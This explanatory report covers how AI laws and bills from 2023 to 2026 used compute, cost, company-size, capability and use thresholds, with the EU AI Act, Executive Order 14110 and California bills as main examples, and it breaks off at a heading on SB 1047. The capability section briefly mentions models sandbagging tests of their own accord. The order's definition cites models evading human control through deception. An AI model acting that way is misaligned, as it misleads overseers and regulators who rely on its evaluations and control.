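# How AI laws and bills combined compute, cost and capability criteria, 2023 to 2026

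## What the criteria measure and how a law can join them

Since 2023, the European Union, South Korea and several US states have enacted laws for companies that build the most advanced AI models, the general-purpose ones behind products such as ChatGPT. Many more bills have failed or are still pending. The laws usually require companies to publish a safety plan, test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Legislators do not want to impose these duties on most of the people and firms that train AI models, such as students and small companies, so each law needs a trigger, a test that determines whether it covers a particular model, system or company.

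Drafters have used five criteria to set when a law's requirements apply: the computation used to train a model, the cost of that training, the size of the company, what the model can do, and where people use it. Legislators want to prevent harm, but nobody can measure harm in advance, so they use these criteria as proxies. Each proxy is inaccurate in a different way.

A trigger also has to be clear, so that a company can tell whether a law applies to it, preferably before it spends the money. Many policy proposals refer only to "advanced systems" or "systems with dangerous capabilities". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that a number can define which systems such phrases cover.

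### Scope and duty

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) divides the drafter's task into five questions: which risks does the law address, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric does concern begin, and what must developers of models above that value do? The metric and its value set the law's scope, meaning who it covers, and the answer to the last question is the duty it imposes.

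The distinction matters most for capability. Many laws that seem to regulate dangerous capabilities mention them only in the duties they impose. A developer comes into scope because it used enough computation or earned enough revenue, and then has to find out what its model can do. The capability test cannot bring in a model that the scope left out, so the developer of a small model that is good at designing pathogens owes nothing under such a law.

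Legislators have found it easier to agree on duties than on scope. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine frameworks from US states, the EU and industry, with analysis running to June 2026. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks, but they differ on which developers and models have to comply.

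### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over a very long series of calculations. Each arithmetic step is an operation, which many texts abbreviate as FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute is the total number of operations, and a compute threshold is the number above which a duty or a legal presumption applies. Hardware speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), is easy to confuse with training compute. CSIS, for example, defines "FLOPs" as operations per second when it means the total.

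For the kind of model at issue here, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters active for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

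A model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 35 trillion tokens, would use an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26 operations. This is just above the 10^26 threshold for a "frontier model" in most US texts. With 30 trillion tokens, the same model would use 9 × 10^25 operations and fall short of the threshold. The 10^26 figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023.

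The formula counts only "active" parameters, meaning those used in the arithmetic for a given token. In a common design called a mixture of experts, each token passes through only part of the model, so a model with two trillion parameters in total may count as 500 billion.

One can also calculate compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 chips a year. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, so they would need more chips or more time.

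A major advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts and calculate it when training ends, because large runs are expensive and they plan them in detail. A law can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protection against theft. In principle, the owner of the data centre can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU and US rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has set up an independent technical check.

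Its main weakness is that operations measure effort and say little directly about results. Better methods and better data produce a more able model from the same number of operations, so the ability that corresponds to any fixed threshold rises from year to year. There are also several ways to gain ability without adding much to the count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much some of them save:

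- Knowledge distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and related ways of reusing an existing model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about 10.
- Model expansion, which enlarges a trained model instead of starting afresh, saves between 20% and 76%.
- Heavier use of computation when the model answers questions can replace computation in training. Spending 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount per answer usually saves a factor of about 100.

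Taken at face value, the last estimate means that a user willing to pay could get a model trained with 10^24 operations to match one trained with 10^26. The paper says the exchange works only within limits and warns that its numbers come from experiments designed for other purposes.

Drafters also have to decide which operations count toward training compute. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers fine-tune a model on smaller sets of chosen examples. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total when they wrote. The largest addition they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was 14%. Pistillo and Villalobos found Executive Order 14110 unclear on this point and proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds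 15% of the original compute.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Counts of existing models are harder to trust. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that about 20 models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, while CSIS used the same group's data and counted about 18 in May 2026, including three above 10^26. CSIS counted notable models then on the market, which may explain part of the gap. Developers also seldom publish a model's training compute, so both counts rest largely on outside estimates.

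### Cost, company size, capability and use

A cost criterion measures what it cost to train a model. This cost closely tracks compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an optimistic $1.80 an hour to rent an Nvidia H100 chip and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A developer can budget for the cost before training but knows the exact figure only afterwards. The criterion is meant to exempt developers who could never afford such a run.

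The weakness of a cost threshold is that cost depends partly on accounting. A company that owns its chips must price its own machine time, and one that rents them may get a discount. The price of compute also falls. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips. On their figures, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would pay for twice as many by 2026. A cost threshold fixed in dollars therefore corresponds to a higher compute threshold as prices fall.

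A revenue or spending criterion measures the company rather than the model. Annual sales or spending on AI development show whether a company can afford the paperwork and testing. The past year's figure is available before training begins, and auditors already check revenue. But these figures don't necessarily reflect how dangerous a model is. A new laboratory with rich investors and no product has almost no revenue, whatever model it is training. A spending test works better for such a laboratory. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as CSIS describes it, would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computation for one model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous twelve months.

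A capability criterion comes closest to what legislators worry about. It depends on what a model can do, as determined by a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), experts who try to draw out dangerous behaviour, or an official's judgement. Developers can test a model only during or after training, and Heim and Koessler considered forecasts made before training still highly unreliable in 2024.

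The tests are also fragile. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A model might also underperform of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging. If a good score brings legal duties, a developer who wants to avoid them can choose tests that the model is likely to do badly on, or train it to do badly. The developer has much less incentive to do this when a law mentions capability only in its duties, because the developer is in scope whatever the result.

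A use-based criterion covers a system of any size if someone uses it in a particular setting, such as hiring, lending or health care. It suits harms that arise from the setting. A program that sorts job applications unfairly is unfair whether it took 10^20 or 10^26 operations to train, and Heim and Koessler agree that compute thresholds usually make no sense for such harms. The intended use is known when a company puts the system on the market, but the actual use is known only later. Use-based criteria work less well for general-purpose models, which have no single use. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous before any customer has chosen a setting for it.

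Academics also often discuss two other measures, effective compute and direct estimates of risk. Effective compute adjusts training compute for progress in methods by counting the operations a model would have needed with older techniques. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using it because there was no agreed way to measure it. They thought direct estimates of risk were ideal in theory but too immature for regulators to rely on alone.

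### Ways of joining the criteria

Each criterion produces different errors, so most drafters use more than one. A joint test covers only developers that meet every criterion, while an alternative test covers those that meet at least one. Suppose a law sets thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up with $40 million in sales trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a software group with $90 billion in sales trains one with 2 × 10^25. The law would cover neither company under a joint test and both under an alternative test.

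A joint test, which requires every criterion to be met, protects small companies but also lets a developer avoid the law by missing just one criterion. The main test in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was joint. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it required both more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. Falling prices would have made the cost criterion the harder of the two to meet over time. An alternative test, which requires only one criterion to be met, prevents this kind of avoidance but covers everyone who meets the loosest criterion.

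A law with tiers can apply some of its duties to a developer instead of all or none. It can impose light duties on every developer above a compute threshold and heavier duties on those that also meet a test of company size. California's SB 53 of 2025 calls this second group "large frontier developers". In the example, the start-up would owe the light duties and the software group would owe none.

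Under a rebuttable presumption, crossing a numerical threshold creates a legal assumption that stands unless the developer shows it to be wrong. The regulator can act on a figure that is easy to obtain, and the developer, who knows the model best, has to produce the evidence against the assumption. Designation lets an official bring in a particular model or company that the thresholds do not cover. It is the most flexible device and the least predictable for the developer, so a law that uses it normally lists what the official must consider.

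### The trigger in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines several of these methods. It has use-based rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, and separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must provide documentation and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must meet additional requirements.

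Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model can enter the upper tier in two ways. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. The second is for the Commission, the EU's executive, to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

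So the European test is legally a capability test, and compute is the evidence that triggers it. High-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard, which would oblige the Commission to adjust the compute threshold as the leading models improve. The Commission has the power to do so under Article 51(3).

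A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but Article 52(2) lets it argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must weigh: the number of parameters, the quality and amount of training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A small model trained by distillation can therefore enter the systemic-risk tier with far less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but only after the Commission has identified and designated it.

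Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. Capability is therefore part of both the European law's scope and the duties it imposes.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), which explain how it would apply the lower tier, treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission chose this test because it wanted one that small firms could check easily and thought a full list of capabilities unworkable. It describes 10^23 operations as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of data, which is about 17 trillion tokens by the formula above.

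The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech is not covered, although it exceeds the compute threshold, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be covered. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

They also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the threshold is one third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the threshold is one third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other model.

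The EU has kept the 10^25 threshold despite calls to raise it. When the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the technology industry group CCIA objected that it left an "outdated compute threshold" in place, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported. Some researchers also wanted a higher threshold; Ansari cites a recommendation of 10^26 with periodic review. The final version of the package, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, including the one that sets the threshold. It did postpone the use-based rules; according to the information site *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for high-risk uses such as employment moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

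### Compute as a first filter, and Hooker's objections

When the first compute thresholds appeared, researchers disagreed about whether they made sense. The two fullest statements of the arguments date from 2024. Much has changed in AI since then, but legislators still use those arguments.

Heim and Koessler defended compute only as a first filter. They described a chain of correlations: more compute goes with a lower error in predicting text, a lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Because none of these correlations is tight, they called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They argued that such a metric can support light and provisional duties, but that burdensome and final ones need a better metric. In their view, governments should use compute to find out which models exist and to require their developers to test them. The test results should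 then determine which safeguards a model needs, and developers should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary.

They pointed to similar arrangements elsewhere. US environmental officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they order a full risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. They thought both Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act mostly kept compute to this role.

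In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute is itself an unsound filter because its link to risk is uncertain and changing fast. She also argued that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number. Her evidence came largely from small models that had outperformed larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion.

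That evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns the number of parameters, and compute also depends on the amount of training data. By the formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than training a model with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Some of the small models may have outperformed larger ones because they were trained with at least as much compute.

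Hooker's objections about measurement have held up better. The texts of the time did not settle how to count compute for a mixture of experts, several models averaged together, or a chain of models that each fall below the threshold. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and Hooker noted that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. She also stressed that work done after training, or while a model answers questions, can greatly improve its abilities without adding to its training compute.

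Heim and Koessler accepted that such improvements could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They doubted that the improvements would let a model overtake others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a low reported training cost, gave their critics a prominent counterexample.

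The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since both would add other measures to compute. They differ on what to do about a dangerous model that the filter misses. Heim and Koessler accept some misses in exchange for a test that is cheap and available early, and leave part of the problem to other laws. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one, so that roughly the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures, would receive closer examination. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income and moves with it.

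A ranking would keep up with technical progress without new legislation, and it would give regulators a steady supply of models to examine. It would also remove some of the certainty that makes compute attractive as a criterion, because a developer cannot know before training how its model will rank against others that do not exist yet. A percentile would also select the same share of models each year, regardless of how many are dangerous.

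## Executive Order 14110 and its reporting rule (2023 to 2025)

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), brought the threshold of 10^26 operations into US law. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 reached private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on, and "dual-use" means it can be used for both useful and dangerous purposes. The section also covered large computing clusters and foreign customers of US cloud providers.

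A company had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how it protected both from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, though Section 4.2 did not itself require anyone to run them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

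### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

A model must meet all five conditions in Section 3(k). First, it must have been trained on broad data, which excludes a program trained only on X-ray images. Second, it "generally uses self-supervision", which means it learns by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without people labelling the examples. This is the usual method for language models. Third, it must have "at least tens of billions of parameters", a phrase that gives no exact minimum. Fourth, it must be applicable across a wide range of contexts.

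The fifth condition, a capability criterion, is that the model performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or could easily be modified to do so. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

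The words about easy modification matter because modifying a model costs far less than training one. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), notes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre put the cost of training at tens of millions of dollars and the cost of modification at a few hundred dollars. Such a modification can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The definition therefore covers a model even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse.

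The order does not specify what counts as "high levels of performance" or "easily". Scharre told Time magazine that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*). The reporting duty also covered planned training, but a developer cannot test a model it has not yet trained. The word "potential" in section 4.2 partly addresses this problem.

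Section 4.2(b) set a test that was easier to check. It told the Secretary to define "technical conditions" for the models subject to reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training used primarily biological sequence data. Because both kinds of operations counted, a developer could not avoid reporting by training with integer arithmetic. Some press reports, including one by CIO Dive, wrongly gave the threshold in operations per second.

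### Whether a model had to meet both tests

*The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the numerical conditions do not expressly require a model to be a dual-use foundation model, although the disclosures concern only such models. It says the likely reason is that any model above either threshold would necessarily meet the definition.

That is plausible for the size condition at 10^26 operations. By the usual formula, a model with 20 billion active parameters would need about 830 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, so a model above it would almost certainly have tens of billions of parameters. But the number of operations doesn't show that a model has broad uses or dangerous abilities.

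The explanation fails for biological models. A model with 3 billion parameters passes 10^23 operations after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens, but it is too small to meet the definition. If it were trained only on protein sequences, it would probably also fail the conditions on broad data and range of contexts. Tim Fist, also writing for CNAS, interpreted the lower threshold as aimed at such narrow models. If a model had to meet both the definition and the compute threshold, the biological threshold would have covered almost no models, which is a good reason to read the compute thresholds as sufficient on their own.

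Under Section 4.2(b), the technical conditions determined which models were subject to reporting, and meeting the definition alone was not enough. Scientific American, however, described the duty as applying to models with tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk.

The Commerce Department did not fully resolve the ambiguity when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024. The introduction to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes a rule that is meant for dual-use foundation models that also meet the technical conditions. The draft regulation, however, applies to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A company would have had to notify the department of such a run based on compute alone, whatever the model could do. The department would then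 have sent the company questions, mainly about dual-use foundation models.

The readings give different results for four hypothetical models:

| Model | Number alone | Number and definition | Draft rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with dangerous abilities, 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Must notify |
| Weather model, 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered | Must notify |
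| Protein model with 3 billion parameters, 2 × 10^23 operations | Covered | Not covered | Left to a separate survey |
| General-purpose model skilled at cyberattacks, 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | No notice |

The fourth model meets the order's definition of a dangerous model but falls outside the reporting requirement under every reading. Only a change in the technical conditions could have made it subject to the requirement.

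### Where 10^26 came from

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in congressional testimony four months earlier. On 19 April 2023, Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate committee that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, such as those above 10^27 "bit operations". He was proposing reports on runs above 10^26 operations by 22 June, the date given in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's record of a later hearing. The two figures may be close, because 10^27 bit operations come to about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations if each operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit operations.

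RAND also helped with the drafting, though accounts differ on how much. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 to demand an explanation. Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, while a RAND spokesperson spoke of initial recommendations. He also wrote that the order took up all six recommendations in RAND testimony of 19 September 2023. The letter is partisan, and much of it accuses the administration of planning to censor speech. But Matheny's testimony independently shows that the reporting duty, its legal basis and the numerical threshold were all in circulation before the order.

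The order does not explain why RAND or the White House chose 10^26 operations over, say, 3 × 10^25. Officials explained the choice by comparing it with existing models. One told reporters that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market", according to CIO Dive, and Scharre heard at a briefing that it would probably capture the next generation. Leaked information suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

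How soon the next generation of models would reach the threshold depended on how fast training compute grew. Scharre assumed that the training compute of large models doubled about every 10 months, while Henshall cited Epoch AI's figure of six months. A fivefold increase takes about 2.3 doublings, so counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the first model at the threshold would have appeared in early 2025 at Scharre's rate and in spring 2024 at Epoch AI's.

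The 10^26 figure therefore marked a position slightly ahead of the leading models of 2023. Nobody had shown that danger began there.

### Why biology had a lower threshold

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, and not even an informal explanation from officials is available for it. According to Morrison Foerster, training GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations. That is about three times the biological threshold and 1/318 of the general one, so a biological model could come into scope with less training compute than GPT-3.

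The best available explanation for the order's lower threshold comes from Fist, who was not one of the drafters. Narrow models need far less computation than general-purpose models trained on text, so a threshold designed for general-purpose models would miss them. Fist considered narrow biological models a clear route to serious harm in the near term, and cited a paper showing how a system trained to find medicines could be run in reverse. That example supports concern about specialist models in general, but the lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a system for finding medicines may learn from chemical structures instead.

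Biological weapons were also a prominent concern in Washington at the time. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had told senators in July 2023 that AI tools might greatly accelerate work on such weapons within two or three years. His forecast helps explain why biology got its own clause, but it was about general AI systems and doesn't support the figure of 10^23 in particular. The order treated the science as unsettled. Section 4.4 commissioned a National Academies study of how models trained on biological data could increase risks, and asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify which types of model might pose them.

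### The power to change the numbers

The drafters expected both figures to go out of date. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Scharre saw the regular updates as an answer to the criticism that AI moves too fast for any fixed compute threshold. The Secretary could also have replaced compute with another technical measure, since the order did not require the conditions to be numbers of operations.

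People disagreed about which way the threshold should move. *On the Executive Order*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic who calls 10^26 "extremely high for a reporting requirement" and hopes for a lower figure. The essay replies that a threshold low enough to affect companies beyond the major laboratories would have provoked a strong reaction and been hard to sell to the administration. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* noted that 10^26 might not be a high bar in five or ten years, and that officials could easily extend the rules to more models once the legal framework existed. In 2024, by contrast, the Commerce Department said that future updates might limit how many more companies came into scope.

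### Why the order created a duty to report

An executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president the necessary power. The administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the president direct industry in the interest of national defence. The Act also lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether US industry can support national defence.

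This power suited a reporting requirement because Commerce could ask companies what they were training and treat the answers as a survey of the defence industry. The department justified its proposed rule on that basis. It argued that makers of weapons, surveillance equipment and security software would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how many US companies were developing the models, how reliable and secure the models were, and what an adversary could do with them. The inquiry included the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

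Unlike a licensing system, the order didn't let the government forbid training or release until it gave approval. Scharre noted that the order also didn't say what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC that the department would judge the measures and hold companies accountable, but section 4.2 gave it no procedure for doing so.

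Experts disagreed about whether the Act could support stronger action. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Henshall that the government could prevent a model's release or even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, called even compulsory disclosure "very aggressive" and thought action against an unsafe model would be "a stretch". He did not expect a challenge to the reporting duty, because almost all the companies were already working with the government voluntarily. Blanchard's view fits the text of the order better, since the order only required developers to provide information.

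The reporting duty was also vulnerable because it relied on the Defense Production Act. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned that a court might reject this use of the Act or that a new administration might overturn the reporting requirements.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

Reporting began before there was a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy*, Raul and Mushka wrote that developers already had to report vital information, and noted a campaign in Congress and industry to weaken or remove the order.

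On 11 September 2024, the bureau proposed a rule that would have required anyone conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, to notify it each quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The proposed rule covered companies, other organisations and individuals, and expressly included universities and non-profit bodies (Federal Register, 2024). After reporting a run, a developer with nothing further to declare would have had to confirm this for seven quarters.

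The draft also answered some measurement questions that the order had left open. It counted one multiplication combined with one addition as two operations, in line with industry practice. It defined training to include fine-tuning as well as pre-training, which Pistillo and Villalobos had found unclear in the order. However, the order counted the operations used to train a model, while the draft counted those in a "training run". If a developer trained a model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each, the total would exceed the threshold but neither stage would. The draft's broad definition of a training run might have allowed the bureau to add the stages together.

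The bureau asked for comments by 11 October on the quarterly schedule, the safe storage of sensitive information and the thresholds. It kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and left the 10^23 threshold for biological models to a separate survey. It expected the rule to take about 5,000 hours a year across all respondents.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters. Cruz therefore greatly overstated the order's reach when he complained, in a letter sent two days after the proposal, that the order let officials monitor every company developing "or even considering developing, an AI model".

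Others criticized the number itself. In *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL the same month, the investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. The objection is weak against the federal rule, which would have let a company train such a model as long as it reported the run. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face made a more relevant criticism, close to Hooker's, that better small models were already making the metric obsolete. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, accepted that the thresholds were imprecise but called this a poor argument for doing nothing.

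### Whether any model crossed the threshold

No public estimate from the order's first year put a released model above 10^26 operations. Henshall reported on 1 November 2023 that nobody had trained a model that large. In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing an Epoch AI study from that April. The Associated Press reported the same month that no public model met both the compute and cost criteria in California's SB 1047, though some companies had probably begun to build one that would. The AP report is slightly weaker evidence about the federal threshold, because a model could pass 10^26 operations without meeting California's cost criterion.

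These estimates do not cover the order's last four months. They also include only released models, whereas companies had to report once they planned to train a model, which could be long before its release. The Defense Production Act kept the reports confidential.

### The revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The proposed rule had not taken effect. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, a list of the rule's official documents, still showed only the September 2024 proposal.

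The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but not the Commerce Department's authority under the Defense Production Act, which it held through Executive Order 13603 of 2012. A later president could therefore restore the reporting requirement without new legislation. When Trump addressed oversight of advanced models again in 2026, he chose a voluntary arrangement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

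## Thresholds for computing clusters and cloud customers

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 also set a threshold for hardware, requiring reports on large computing clusters, which are sets of machines linked closely enough to work on one task. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign customers who rent machines from US cloud providers to train large models. California's SB 1047 later combined a cluster threshold with customer checks, and US chip-export rules now measure computing capacity in their own unit.

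A computing cluster is easier to detect than a training run because it fills a large building, draws a lot of electricity and exists before the run starts. Officials who know the locations of the largest clusters also know where the largest runs could take place.

A cluster's operator can also help a regulator check a developer's report of how much compute it used. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed. The regulator could compare that maximum with the developer's figure. This check doesn't work when the developer owns the cluster, because both figures then come from the same company.

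Capacity shows only what somebody could train. A cluster above the threshold may spend all its time answering users' questions or forecasting the weather.

### The order's cluster test

The White House order set a reporting requirement for computing clusters that met all three of its conditions. The machines had to be in a single data centre. They had to be connected "transitively" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, so two machines counted as connected if a chain of such links joined them. The cluster also needed a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

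The 10^20 figure is a speed in operations per second, while the order's 10^26 threshold for models is a total number of operations. A cluster that only just met the speed test would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach that total at its maximum speed. At 40% of the maximum, which is more realistic, it could train a reportable model in about 29 days. A cluster a tenth as fast could do it in about 290 days, but its owner did not have to report the cluster.

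An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The law firm Morrison Foerster put the figure at around 50,000 because it used a rating of 1,979 trillion, which assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. The order didn't specify which rating to use, so a cluster of between roughly 50,000 and 100,000 H100s could be above or below the threshold depending on the rating.

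The rule proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024 settled this point by counting speed "without sparsity", which supports the figure of 100,000 chips. It also raised the networking condition to over 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower links, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, which would have included clusters spread over several buildings. Owners would have had to notify the government of a cluster they planned to acquire within six months, so it could have learned of the cluster before it existed.

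Under the draft, after receiving a notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have sent the cluster's owner questions on four listed topics, all about models. The list did not include the cluster's location or capacity, although the order required owners to report both. The list was open-ended, so the bureau could have added questions.

### Foreign customers of US cloud providers

Section 4.2(c) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Providers would also have to stop foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers passed on the same information.

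Until the department set its own conditions, a model counted if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the order's cluster test. This definition was narrower than the duty on US developers, who had to report any model above 10^26 operations, whatever machines they used. It also had no lower threshold for biological models, probably because the legal basis was a national emergency over malicious cyber activity.

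A separate clause would have required identity checks regardless of the size of the customer's work. Foreign resellers would have had to verify who opened an account and keep the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. The Secretary could exempt providers from the rules for particular resellers or types of account, for example where a reseller followed good security practice.

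At the end of January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers and their resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report the training of large models. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order a year later. The revocation ended the instruction to report training, but identity checks still had a legal basis in Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which addresses foreign misuse of US cloud services.

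### Cluster operators under SB 1047

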